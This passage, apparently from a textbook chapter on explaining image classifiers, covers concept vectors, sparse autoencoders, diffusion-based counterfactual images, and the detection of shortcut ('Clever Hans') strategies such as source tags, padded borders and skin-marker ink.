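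The repetitions are necessary because even a meaningless set of images yields a vector. In GoogLeNet, a convolutional network, "dotted" at first got a high score for zebras in one layer, but the statistical test rejected the vectors for "dotted". In all the results that passed the test, "striped" was the most important texture for zebras. The same network's "apron" class was sensitive to the concept "female", which was not among its training labels. About 30 images per concept were enough to show that the "dumbbell" class depended on arms.

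Kim and colleagues also tested TCAV in an experiment where they roughly knew the right answer. They wrote captions such as "cab" into photographs and trained four networks on them, each with a different share of wrong captions. To find out what each network relied on, they measured its accuracy on photographs without captions. All four recognized cabs mainly from the picture, but how much they used the caption to recognize cucumbers depended on how often the captions had been wrong in training. The TCAV scores showed the same pattern.

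TCAV measures how often a concept raises the score, but not by how much. It also relies on gradients, so saturation affects it. If h and t were the layer's activity in the two-region classifier and every horse photograph had a tag, S would be 0 for every photograph. The TCAV score for "source tag" would then be 0, which normally means that a concept never supports the class, even though removing the tag would flip the decision.

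The linear classifier in step 3 can also pick up a suppressor, a neuron that helps separate the two sets without carrying information about the concept. Subtracting each neuron's average activity on one set from its average on the other avoids this, because a neuron with the same average on both gets a value of 0. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) uses this difference because it is also less sensitive to the choice of example images.

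### A heatmap for each concept

TCAV describes a whole class, while *concept relevance propagation* (CRP) explains a single decision by combining the search for concepts with layer-wise relevance propagation. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* treats each filter in a chosen layer as a possible concept. The backward pass starts from the class score as usual. At the chosen layer, the program keeps the relevance of one filter, sets the relevance of the others to zero, and continues to the pixels, producing a heatmap for that filter alone.

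Since LRP passes on relevance in fixed proportions, the heatmaps of all the filters in a layer add up to the ordinary heatmap. The values in each filter's heatmap sum to that filter's contribution to the score.

To name a filter, CRP selects the images in which it was most relevant to a class, because a filter can be very active in an image without contributing to the score. For a photograph of a Northern Flicker, a spotted woodpecker, the ordinary heatmap mostly highlighted the head. CRP separated the evidence into a red spot and a black eye on the head, dots on the body, and longer dots and stripes on the wings. The dots contributed the most. A user can also trace a filter's relevance back to earlier filters. In a picture of a bee-eater, a filter for "animal on branch" drew on filters for wood and colourful feathers.

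Choosing the names still takes judgement, and the heatmap for a polysemantic filter mixes several concepts. CRP also shares LRP's limitations, including its dependence on the chosen rules and on how the network is written.

*ConEx* automates the choice of concepts. It generates a list of properties for each class, such as "yellow beak", and uses a segmentation model to find them in images. One measure then compares a concept's vector with the activity that new examples of the concept produce, and a separate measure compares the vector with the gradient of the class score. For a single image, *ConEx* also hides the region where it found the concept and records the relative fall in the class probability. For a yellow beak, this directly tests the effect of the beak region but doesn't isolate the effect of its colour.

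### Sparse autoencoders

TCAV and *ConEx* need a list of concepts, so they can miss concepts nobody thought to include. Researchers can look for directions without such a list by using a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a second, much smaller network, trained on the activity in one layer of a trained classifier or other vision model, which is left unchanged. The SAE represents that activity using a few active features out of many.

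The encoder turns an activity vector e, for example that of one image patch, into a longer list of feature values z. The decoder then tries to rebuild e from z:

z = ReLU(W_enc(e − b) + c) and ê = W_dec z + b,

where the matrices W and the biases b and c are learned. Each column dₖ of W_dec is the direction of one feature. Training minimizes

‖e − ê‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …).

The first term penalizes reconstruction error, and the second penalizes feature activity. A larger λ gives fewer active features but a worse reconstruction. TopK autoencoders drop the second term and keep only the K largest feature values. Some versions add a term that revives features that have stopped responding to anything.

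For the two-neuron example, an autoencoder could learn these three features:

- wheel = ReLU(e₁ − e₂)
- feather = ReLU(e₂ − e₁)
- stripes = ReLU(2.5e₁ + 2.5e₂ − 2.5)

When the activity is (0.7, 0.7), only "stripes" is active, with a value of 1, and the decoder turns it back into (0.7, 0.7). Values of 0.7 for both "wheel" and "feather" would reconstruct the activity equally well. But with λ = 0.1, the penalty would be 0.14 instead of 0.1, so training favours the single feature.

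Real autoencoders are much larger. Chiaburu and colleagues used 12,288 features for patch vectors with 384 or 768 entries. There is no agreed number of features. With too many, an autoencoder may split "striped belly" into one feature for stripes and another for bellies. A general feature may also stop responding to cases that a more specific feature covers. Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026) add in *ClasSAE* that autoencoders trained from different random starting points find substantially different features. Their method uses class labels during training to assign features to classes. This makes it easier to find the features for "Siamese cat", but someone still has to work out which property of the cat each one represents.

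### Naming features and tracing their causes

To name a feature, people usually look at the images and patches where it is most active. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), people named about 6,600 features this way, from all layers of three vision transformers. Features in early layers mostly represented colours and lines, while later ones represented objects and their parts. One early feature responded to L-shaped corners, but only if the corner lay within a single patch. In a blind comparison, both the researchers and 16 non-experts found that features in every layer were easier to interpret than neurons.

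A feature that is active on one patch of an image may be responding to something in another, because attention moves information between patches. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, describe a feature that was most active on a patch of bare floor. They applied an attribution method to the feature's value instead of a class score, and the heatmap highlighted spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. The feature was active only when pills and a frowning face appeared together, so they named it "despair".

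In insertion tests, a feature's activity recovered faster when patches were inserted in the heatmap's order than when the most active patches came first. In an inspection of 100 features per layer, displaced features were rare before layer 9 but made up about 14% at layer 22. Judging which features were displaced was subjective, but the result suggests that names based only on active patches are often wrong in late layers.

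### Replacing a transformer's computation

These tests show what activates a feature, not what the feature does to the decision. To find that out, a program can remove feature k from the activity,

e′ = e − zₖdₖ,

and let the rest of the network compute a new score. It changes the original activity instead of using the decoder's reconstruction, so reconstruction errors don't affect the comparison. Removing "stripes" from (0.7, 0.7) leaves (0, 0). The "zebra" score e₁ + e₂ falls from 1.4 to 0, while the "car" score e₁ − e₂ stays at 0.

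*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* extends this idea to a whole vision transformer. It trains an autoencoder for every layer and describes the computation as a network of features, in which each feature influences those in the next layer. Testing every connection by removal would take too long, so it estimates the influence of feature u on the score m through a later feature d as

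∂m/∂d × ∂d/∂u × (u − u′),

where u′ is the median value of u over many images. Suppose that u is 2 above its median, each unit of u raises d by 0.5, and each unit of d raises the score by 3. The estimated influence is then 3 × 0.5 × 2 = 3.

The program selects the most influential features in the last layer and works backwards from them. For a picture of a Granny Smith apple, the early layers contributed features for green. Features for round shapes appeared in layer 6, features for round fruits in layer 8, and a feature specific to Granny Smiths in layer 9.

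To check these accounts, the researchers kept only the selected features, set the others to their median values, and measured how much of the class score remained. In a standard vision transformer, an average of 94% remained across different numbers of selected features, compared with 61% for selected neurons and 30% for random features. Removing the selected features from one layer also reduced the activity of the selected features in later layers by an average of 55%, compared with 36% for randomly selected features.

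This is good evidence that the selected features account for most of the decision, but weaker evidence that people understand it, because the network of features also contains nodes for whatever the autoencoders failed to reconstruct. One of these nodes helped produce a feature for the left side of objects. The method also averages over patches and does not explain what the attention steps do.

### How interpretable are the features?

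An autoencoder can reconstruct activity accurately with features that nobody can name. Chiaburu and colleagues tested this for 27 combinations of three vision transformers, three image collections and three types of autoencoder. They scored up to 200 features in each case:

1. Find the ten images that activate the feature most, divide each into 16 squares, and have a captioning model describe every square.
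2. Give a language model the captions and feature values for five of these images and ask for the common concept.
3. Give the language model this concept and the captions for the other five images and five random ones, and ask it to predict the feature's value in each square.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual values.

If a feature's name is good, predictions of the feature's values based on it should be accurate. The autoencoders reproduced 89% to 99% of the variance in the activity, but the average correlation between predicted and actual feature values was only 0.02 to 0.43. Even a correlation of 0.43 accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in a feature's values.

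The captions may partly explain the results, because they were often generic and left out visual detail. Many of the autoencoders were also not very sparse. In the standard type, about half of the 12,288 features were active for each patch, while the type with the highest scores had only about 100 active features. But sparsity alone does not explain the results, because TopK autoencoders scored lower than the standard type even though only 20% of their features were active.

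Results were inconsistent across other common measures, such as sparsity, the overlap between feature directions, and the similarity of the images that activate a feature. Only three pairs of measures had a correlation stronger than 0.6, and one of these correlations contradicted the theory behind SAEs, because sparser autoencoders had more strongly overlapping directions. Whether features were better than neurons also depended on the measure. For one vision transformer, features had a higher prediction score than neurons (0.35 against 0.28) but a lower score for the similarity of their images (0.050 against 0.060).

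The human check of the prediction score was small, using 16 people's answers about two features, "branches" and "water". Their scores for 14 images had a correlation of 0.62 with the language model's (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). This result makes it plausible that the score reflects human judgement but does not establish it.

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) avoided language models by changing one property of an image at a time. They used an image generator to make 2,933 pairs of bird pictures that differ in one attribute, such as a solid or a spotted breast, and 2,534 pairs of everyday scenes in which one picture lacks an object. People checked all the scene pairs, but only the bird pairs that an automatic test had flagged. In a later check of unflagged bird pairs, they rejected about 11%.

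For each attribute, a program first selects up to three features that together are active in the right photographs. The pairs then show whether these features respond to the attribute itself:

score = Δ_add − Δ_rem,

where Δ_add is the average change in activity, counted as on or off, of the features for the added attribute, and Δ_rem is the same for the removed attribute. If adding spots switches on the "spotted" features in 40% of pairs, and replacing the solid colour switches off the "solid" features in 30%, the score is 0.4 − (−0.3) = 0.7.

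Klotz and colleagues then compared trained autoencoders with an untrained one and with random activity, and their score dropped to nearly zero for both controls. None of the three existing measures they tested passed this test on both collections. One hardly distinguished trained from untrained autoencoders, another failed only on the birds, and the third was higher for the untrained autoencoder than for the trained ones. A good value on such a measure is therefore not evidence that training found meaningful features.

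Whether more features helped depended on the type of autoencoder. For TopK autoencoders on the bird pictures, the features matched the labels better as their number rose to 2,048, but their response to changed attributes peaked early and then fell sharply. With more features, a program can more easily find some that merely occur together with an attribute. For Matryoshka autoencoders, which nest smaller sets of features inside larger ones, the response to changed attributes in everyday scenes improved up to 2,048 features.

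### When "the model uses concept X" is justified

To show that a classifier uses a concept X, we need evidence that some internal activity responds to X itself, not to something that usually accompanies it, and that changing this activity changes the class score. Image pairs that differ only in X give the most direct evidence of a response to X. The tests by Klotz and colleagues concern only this response, since they involve no class score. TCAV provides some evidence of an effect on the score, but its gradient describes only very small changes, so a user should also remove the concept from the activity and recompute the score.

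*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* found that one of the main features behind the vision transformer's "freight car" class was active on graffiti, which often covers freight cars in ImageNet. The researchers removed this feature, and similar ones for six other classes, then tested how well the network distinguished pictures of the class from pictures that contained only the accompanying cue, such as graffiti without a train. Its score rose from 0.854 to 0.904, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while its ImageNet accuracy hardly changed (0.849 and 0.848). The features therefore affected the decision, and the pictures without a train make it likely that "graffiti" is the right name for the feature.

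A negative result is harder to interpret because an autoencoder may split a concept between two features. If it does, removing either one may barely change the score, since the other compensates. Occlusion understates the importance of interchangeable cues for the same reason. Before concluding that a model ignores a concept, a user should remove all the features that respond to it together and compare the effect with that of removing equally active features chosen at random.

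## Generating images that change the decision

A counterfactual image is the nearest realistic image to the original that receives a different decision, so a person can compare the two and see what changed. Removing a concept from a network's internal activity can show that the score depends on that concept, but it doesn't produce an image to inspect.

Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, describe the search for such an image as an optimization problem. With a target class added, it reads:

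minimize d(x, x′), provided that the classifier assigns x′ to the target class and x′ ∈ M,

where x is the original, x′ is the counterfactual, d measures the distance between them, and M is the set of realistic images. Nobody can write down M, so most methods use a generator, a network trained to produce images that resemble real photographs.

In the two-region classifier, whose threshold is 0.7, removing the tag flips the decision, but removing the horse does not. Removing both also flips it, but changes more of the image than necessary. The counterfactual is therefore the image with the horse but without the tag.

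This tells a reader more about the classifier's rule than the Integrated Gradients heatmap did. The heatmap's values of 0.4 and 0.6 suggest that both regions support the decision, but not that the classifier rejects a horse without a tag. A counterfactual can also add something to the image, which masking with a fixed filler cannot do. If the photograph shows only the horse, most attribution methods give the tag 0 because it is absent. The counterfactual adds a tag, and the decision changes to "horse". Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, note that heatmaps can also miss a classifier's sensitivity to an object's size or to the colours of the whole picture.

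The result depends on how the user measures distance. Suppose both regions can fade gradually. With straight-line distance, the smallest change that flips the decision is to fade the horse to about 0.59 and the tag to about 0.38. If d is the sum of the absolute changes, only the tag fades, to just under 0.11, and the horse stays the same. Many methods use this sum because it favours changing a few things a lot over changing everything a little.

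### Why the smallest change is invisible

Without the requirement that x′ be realistic, the search usually ends in noise that nobody can see. A standard colour image consists of 150,528 numbers. Suppose that a linear classifier gives each of them a weight of 0.002 or −0.002, and that pixel values run from 0 to 1. Changing every number by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, can lower the score by

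150,528 × 0.002 / 255 ≈ 1.18.

Many tiny changes to an image's pixels can flip the classifier's decision if they all push the score in the same direction. Researchers call the changed image an adversarial example. Because it looks identical to the original, it doesn't show a reader which visible features matter.

One solution is to explain only adversarially robust classifiers, which are trained to withstand such noise. Their gradients point towards visible features, but Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022) point out in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* that these classifiers are less accurate than ordinary ones.

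### Swapping parts of two photographs

*Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Goyal, Wu and colleagues, 2019) avoids noise by using only features from real photographs. To explain why a network classified a bird as a crested auklet and not a red-faced cormorant, the method starts with a photograph of each species and copies cells from the cormorant's last feature maps into the auklet's until the decision changes. With 7-by-7 grids, there are 2,401 possible swaps. The program tries them all, keeps the one that most increases the probability of "cormorant", and repeats.

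On a collection of 200 bird species, the decision changed after an average of 5.3 swaps when the two species had similar attributes and 7.4 when the program chose the other species at random. The most important cell in the original photograph stayed the same in 78% of comparisons when only the photograph of the alternative species changed, but in only 42% when the alternative species itself changed. The explanation therefore depends on which alternative species the user asks about.

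The combinations can be implausible, as when the program replaced a bird's head with another bird's long legs. *Making Heads or Tails* (Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) requires both regions to show the same part, such as a wing, which made its swaps 27% more consistent in this respect than a competing method's. The composite picture shown to the user is only an illustration, because the network scored the altered feature maps, not that picture.

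### A generator trained with the classifier

In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, a generator learns to make complete new images that a second network cannot distinguish from photographs. *Explaining in Style* (2021) introduces StylEx, which uses a GAN whose images depend on a long list of numbers called style coordinates. Changing one coordinate may alter a single visible property, such as the size of a cat's pupils.

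StylEx includes the classifier in the generator's training. An encoder turns a photograph into a code, the generator rebuilds the photograph from that code, and training penalizes differences between the classifier's outputs for the original and rebuilt images. Afterwards, a search program changes each coordinate in both directions on many images and selects the coordinate whose change most increases the target class's average score. It then sets aside the images on which this change had a large effect and searches for the next coordinate.

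The table shows how many of 1,000 images received a different decision when the program changed up to ten coordinates.

| Classifier | Generator trained without the classifier | Generator trained with it |
|---|---|---|
| Retinal disease | 0% | 100% |
| Sick or healthy leaves | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Species of wild cat | 18.9% | 66.7% |
| Cat or dog | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| Perceived age of a face | 93.0% | 93.9% |

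When trained without the classifier, the generator produced only retinas that the classifier considered healthy. A generator can therefore make realistic pictures that lack the small details a decision depends on. Cats and dogs, by contrast, differ in so many ways that flipping the classifier's decision for 94% of the images required changing 40 coordinates. Training a new generator for every classifier also takes a lot of computation.

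### One diffusion method step by step

A diffusion model is a network that learns to remove noise from images. Starting from pure noise, it can produce a new picture by removing a little noise at a time. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, were the first to use one for counterfactual images. Their method, DiME, needs no new generator for each classifier. To make a smiling face look serious to a classifier, it works as follows:

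1. Add noise to the photograph x, up to level 60 of 200. The noisy image is z = √α × x + √(1 − α) × ε, where ε is random noise and α falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise increases. Fine details disappear, but the coarse structure of the face remains.
2. Let the diffusion model remove all the noise from a copy of z, which gives a clean image x̂. In the first round, the original photograph serves as x̂.
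3. Compute the loss L = λ_c × (classification loss of x̂) + λ_p × (perceptual distance between x̂ and x). The first term is small if the classifier assigns x̂ to "not smiling", and the second is small if x̂ looks like the original.
4. Compute the gradient of L with respect to x̂, and divide it by √α to approximate the gradient with respect to z.
5. Remove one level of noise from z, and shift the result in the direction that lowers L.
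6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until no noise is left. If the decision has not changed, start again with a larger λ_c.

The clean copy is necessary because the classifier learned from clean photographs. When Jeanneret and colleagues applied the classifier directly to the noisy image, only 19.7% of the decisions changed, compared with 97.9% for the full method. But cleaning a copy in every round is slow. With 60 rounds and up to 60 denoising steps in each, one explanation takes about 1,800 runs of the diffusion model.

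### From faces to a thousand classes

Augustin and colleagues adapted guided diffusion to ImageNet. Their method, DVCE, saves time by estimating the clean image in a single step. With ordinary classifiers, however, it made almost no visible change to the photograph even though the classifier became confident in the new class, so a diffusion model alone does not rule out adversarial noise.

They therefore add a robust classifier as a helper. The program takes the helper's gradient and, if necessary, turns it to within 30 degrees of the gradient of the classifier being explained. A small step in this direction still raises the explained classifier's score. With angles of 15 degrees or less, the pictures often showed no features of the new class. At 30 degrees, the part of the step at right angles to the explained classifier's gradient is half as long as the whole step, so some of what a reader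 sees may come from the helper.

Later methods try to do without the helper, reduce the cost, or limit the change to part of the picture:

- Luu, Le and colleagues (2025), in *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion*, remove part of the classifier's gradient instead of using a robust helper.
- *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (2024) restricts the change to a chosen region, so that a reader can attribute the new decision to that region.
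- Guo, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *MaskDiME*, let the region adapt during the search and report that their method is over 30 times faster than its baseline.
- Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, let users switch named concepts on and off inside the diffusion model.
- Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues (2026), in *CounterFlow*, replace diffusion with flow matching, which trains a network to move an image directly towards the target class and needs much less computation.

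The shortcuts that save time can make the search less reliable. *FiRe* (2026) notes that errors in an estimated clean image can make the classifier's gradients unstable.

### What the images revealed

The ImageNet pictures exposed several unintended cues. When Augustin and colleagues changed photographs towards "tench", a kind of fish, human faces and hands appeared, because many training pictures show an angler holding the fish. Changes towards "white shark" added the bars of diving cages, and changes towards "bee" added flowers but no bee. Changes towards "tiger cat" produced a tiger's face, because ImageNet's training images for this class mistakenly include tigers. Text appeared for "granny smith" with a robust classifier but not with two ordinary ones, so one network may use a shortcut that another does not.

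Counterfactuals can also suggest that a classifier uses sensible evidence. Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, applied Augustin and colleagues' method to a classifier that detects diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs. When the method changed images towards "diseased", it added spots that looked like small haemorrhages and other known signs of the disease. Ten specialists tried to pick out the generated image from sets of three and succeeded 36.3% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing.

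Five ophthalmologists then graded 20 real and 20 generated images as healthy or diseased. They were right about 81% of the real images and 78% of the generated ones. The comparison is small, and the researchers had selected generated images that looked especially realistic. The result shows that the changes are medically recognizable, but it is weaker evidence that the classifier relies on the same signs. The diffusion model added hardly any visible lesions to healthy retinas when guided by the ordinary classifier alone, and the lesions became clear only when a robust classifier helped guide it.

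### Checking where a change came from

A generator may change several things at once. If it erased both the horse and the tag, the two-region classifier's score would fall to 0, and a reader could not tell which change had flipped the decision. Undoing the changes one at a time would show that it was the tag, because restoring only the tag changes the decision back to "horse", while restoring only the horse does not. In the retinal study, a weak penalty on distance let the generator alter blood vessels as well as lesions, while a strong one left traces of the lesions.

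For faces, researchers often use another network to count how many of 40 attributes, such as age or hair colour, differ between the two pictures. DiME changed 3.72 on average when it targeted smiling, compared with 4.63 for an older method, DiVE. But Jeanneret and colleagues warn that a low count can be misleading, because if a classifier relies on several related attributes, its counterfactuals should change all of them. They propose comparing the changes with the correlations between attributes in the data. On this measure, where lower is better, the methods were almost equal, at 2.30 and 2.36. However, a generator can also score well by reproducing correlations that the classifier doesn't use, so undoing individual changes is a more direct test.

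Some changes come from the generator's training data instead of the classifier. In the retinal study, the diffusion model removed lesions even when the classifier gave it little guidance, so a healthy-looking counterfactual is poor evidence that the classifier relies on lesions. A user can check for this problem by running the generator without the classifier to see whether it makes the same change. Jeanneret and colleagues ran a version of this control on faces, and only 8.6% of the decisions flipped. The classifier's guidance therefore caused most of DiME's flips, though not necessarily every visible difference.

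Even a realistic image can flip the decision for a reason that has little to do with what the image shows. Bender and colleagues explain that a classifier's score can have small irregularities even among realistic images, and that a search for the smallest change tends to find them. To test for this, they train a copy of the classifier, starting from a different random point, to imitate the original. If the counterfactual also flips the copy's decision, it probably reflects the classifier's general behaviour.

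One experiment used face photographs in which an added copyright tag was correlated with smiling. DiME flipped 88.5% of the classifier's decisions, but only 12.4% of those flips also worked on a copy of the classifier. SCE, the method proposed in the same paper, flipped 94.0%, and all of those flips worked on the copy. SCE has an advantage in this test because it searches with the gradients of a smoothed copy of the classifier. A flip that fails the test still changes the original network's decision, but it should not be read as a rule about smiles or tags.

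Finally, a single counterfactual can leave out other changes that would also flip the decision. If the two-region classifier had a threshold of 0.95, removing either the horse or the tag would flip the decision. A method that returned only the picture without the tag would not show that the horse was also necessary. Running a randomized method several times may not reveal the other changes. DiME's pictures from five runs looked more varied than DiVE's, but in the experiment with the copyright tag, pairs of DiME counterfactuals changed almost exactly the same attributes.

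SCE instead blocks the changes it has already made and searches again. For a classifier that detects blond hair, one counterfactual darkened the hair, while another gave the face more masculine features. The second change should not affect the decision, so a developer can label such a picture "blond" and add it to the training data.

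## Finding the shortcuts a classifier has learned

The hair-colour classifier that responds to masculine features has learned a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the available data but is irrelevant to the intended task. Researchers also call this a Clever Hans strategy, after a horse that appeared to understand questions and do arithmetic. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans had learned to read his questioners' faces and could not answer when he did not see one. He answered correctly as long as a face was visible, so counting correct answers would not have revealed that he relied on it.

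### Why accuracy on held-out images misses shortcuts

Training reduces a classifier's error on the images provided, and the classifier can learn any cue that helps. Photo collections contain many such cues. Photographers take pictures of aeroplanes against the sky, picture libraries stamp their names in a corner, and every hospital has its own X-ray equipment. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, add that when several cues predict the label, networks tend to learn the one that is easiest to fit. A line of text that always looks the same is much easier to learn than a horse, which can face any direction and stand at any distance.

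Developers usually take their test images from the same collection as the training images, so a shortcut that works on the training images also works on the test images. Suppose a collection has 500 images of class A and 500 of class B, with a small mark on 90% of the A images and 10% of the B images. A classifier that looks only at the mark, labelling marked images A and unmarked images B, classifies 90% of the collection correctly.

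| Test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| New images from the same collection | 90% |
| Images where the mark is equally common in both classes | 50% |
| Only A images without the mark and B images with it | 0% |

As with the watermarked cats and dogs, the average result on the first test set does not reveal the problem, because only a tenth of the images would expose it.

### The horse classifier and the source tag

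The best-known case comes from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), which compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs with 20 object classes. One was a Fisher vector classifier, a relative of the bag-of-words models. It compares small image regions with 256 typical patterns, summarizes the result for the whole image and for seven parts of it, and computes a linear score from these summaries. The other was a convolutional network trained on ImageNet and then on PASCAL VOC.

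The table shows their average precision for some of the classes. Average precision is 100 if every photograph of the class ranks above all other photographs.

| Class | Fisher vector classifier | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | 80.45 | 81.60 |
| Boat | 70.88 | 77.20 |
| Aeroplane | 79.08 | 88.08 |
| Bird | 45.90 | 80.77 |
| Dog | 42.28 | 76.17 |

LRP heatmaps showed that the network recognised horses from the horse and its rider, while the Fisher vector classifier relied on the lower left corner of the picture, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a source tag from the same online picture library. The classifiers' scores don't reveal this problem, because the two seem equally good on horses and the scores for birds and dogs look more suspicious. Apparently nobody had noticed it, although PASCAL VOC had been a standard benchmark for years.

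Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the pictures. When they removed the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognized the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow made the Fisher vector classifier predict "horse". Across the whole test set, the Fisher vector classifier recognized a considerably larger share of the horse photographs with a tag than of those without one, while the network's results differed little between the two groups.

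The tag cannot explain an average precision of 80, because four fifths of the horse photographs don't have one. Many of the untagged photographs came from show-jumping events, and in those the classifier used the hurdles. So it had several strategies, each suited to some of the photographs, whereas the two-region classifier applies one formula to all of them.

Comparing accuracy on photographs with and without hurdles can mislead about whether a classifier uses the hurdles. Both classifiers did better on photographs with hurdles, but the network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and the rider's knees and left out the hurdle. These photographs tend to show the horse from the front in mid-jump, and this pose probably made the horse easier for the network to recognize. Erasing the hurdles would test more directly whether the classifiers use them.

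The Fisher vector classifier relied on water to recognize boats. A shipwreck on land counted as strong evidence against "boat", and boats below the horizon lowered the score because they covered the water. To measure this reliance across a class, Lapuschkin and colleagues divided the average positive relevance per pixel outside the object's bounding box by the average inside it. If the box covers a quarter of the picture and contains 40% of the positive relevance, the ratio is (0.6/0.75) / (0.4/0.25) = 0.5. A high ratio shows reliance on the surroundings. This is not always a mistake, since water does make a boat more likely, but it becomes a problem when someone uses the classifier on boats out of the water, such as those in a dry dock.

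Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest that the network did not rely on the tag because it had already learned filters for animals from ImageNet, which includes related classes such as "zebra". The Fisher vector classifier learned from a small collection and received separate summaries for each part of the picture, which made it easy to use a cue that stays in one corner. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by changing one factor at a time.

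### Spectral relevance analysis

People found the source tag by looking at individual heatmaps, which is impractical for thousands of images. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, which sorts the heatmaps into groups so that a person needs to inspect only a few from each. As an audit of one class, it works as follows:

1. Compute an LRP heatmap for every image of the class.
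2. Shrink each heatmap to a grid of 20 by 20 cells by adding up the relevance in each cell. This makes heatmaps of different sizes comparable.
3. Link each heatmap to the k heatmaps most similar to it, where k is the logarithm of the number of images.
4. Use the pattern of links to find out how many groups there are and which heatmaps belong to each.
5. Look at the images and heatmaps in each group, and work out what they have in common.
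6. Add the suspected cue to some images, remove it from others, and check whether the score changes.

Step 4 uses spectral clustering. Let Wᵢⱼ be 1 if heatmaps i and j are linked and 0 otherwise, and let D be a diagonal matrix with the number of links of each heatmap. The program computes the eigenvalues of

L = D − W.

The number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of groups with no links between them. Real groups are rarely this separate, so the user looks for a few eigenvalues close to zero followed by a jump, called an eigengap.

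Suppose three of five heatmaps highlight a horse and are all linked to one another, while the other two highlight a tag and are linked to each other. The eigenvalues of L are 0, 0, 2, 3 and 3, and the two zeros show that there are two groups. If one horse heatmap is also linked to one tag heatmap, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.52, 2.31, 3 and 4.17. Only one is now zero, but the largest jump is still after the second, which indicates two loosely connected groups. The eigenvectors for the small eigenvalues show which heatmaps belong to each group. For the real data, Lapuschkin and colleagues used a rescaled version of L so that they could compare classes with different numbers of images.

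SpRAy found four groups among the Fisher vector classifier's horse heatmaps: horses with riders; hurdles and similar surroundings; tags in upright photographs; and tags in wide photographs. The tag probably formed two groups because SpRAy compares heatmaps cell by cell, and the tag's cells depend on the shape of the photograph. Clustering the photographs themselves revealed no separate groups, since the tag covers very few pixels. The network's heatmaps also formed a single group.

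SpRAy can also suggest which classes to inspect first, because a small second eigenvalue means that a class's heatmaps almost fall into separate groups. Among the Fisher vector classifier's 20 classes, this eigenvalue was smallest for "horse" and second smallest for "boat", the two classes where the classifier relied most obviously on something other than the object.

### The borders around aeroplanes

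The analysis also revealed a shortcut in the network, which had seemed less reliant on shortcuts than the other classifier. The eigenvalues for "aeroplane" had unusually large gaps, and one small group of heatmaps highlighted the top and bottom edges of the picture. Lapuschkin and colleagues had earlier looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing this.

This happened because the network accepts only square pictures, so a program had extended each photograph by repeating the pixels along its border. This adds smooth blue stripes above and below a photograph of an aeroplane in flight.

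To test whether the network used the stripes, the researchers made the pictures square in other ways. Every alternative lowered the average "aeroplane" score for photographs of aeroplanes. Random noise lowered it most, because noise is the opposite of a smooth stripe. Stripes in a random colour lowered it less, and sky-blue stripes only a little. On photographs without aeroplanes, smooth stripes in a suitable colour raised the "aeroplane" score. The effect was larger for wide photographs, which need stripes at the top and bottom, than for upright ones, which need them at the sides.

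This test is stronger evidence than the heatmaps alone because it covered thousands of photographs and the alternatives affected the score in the order the hypothesis predicts. The network used the stripes as a limited shortcut, since most of the relevance for "aeroplane" still fell on the aeroplanes.

### Shortcuts in medical images

In medicine, researchers have often discovered shortcuts by testing a classifier on images from hospitals it wasn't trained on. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems and trained a network on data from two of them. The network ranked a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it 93.1% of the time on new X-rays from those two systems, but 81.5% of the time on X-rays from the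 third.

Pneumonia was much more common at one of the two training systems, so recognizing the hospital helped with diagnosis. A network trained only to recognize the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays. Zech and colleagues then varied how common the disease was in the training data. When one system had ten times the pneumonia rate of the other, the network did better on new images from those two systems than a network trained on equal rates, but the improvement did not carry over to the third system. This experiment identifies the cause without any heatmap. The heatmaps could add where in the image to look, for instance at the metal markers technicians use to show left and right.

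Dermatologists often draw on the skin around a suspicious mole with a violet pen, so a melanoma classifier might learn to associate ink with cancer. Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) tested this possibility in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*. They photographed 130 moles, 107 of them harmless, with and without ink. A commercial network correctly cleared 84.1% of the harmless moles without ink but only 45.8% of the same moles with ink, which raised the number of false alarms from 17 to 58. When the researchers cropped the pictures to remove the ink, the network cleared 97.2% of the harmless moles.

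Each mole served as its own comparison, so this evidence is about as clear as such evidence gets, but someone had to suspect the ink before they could test for its effect.

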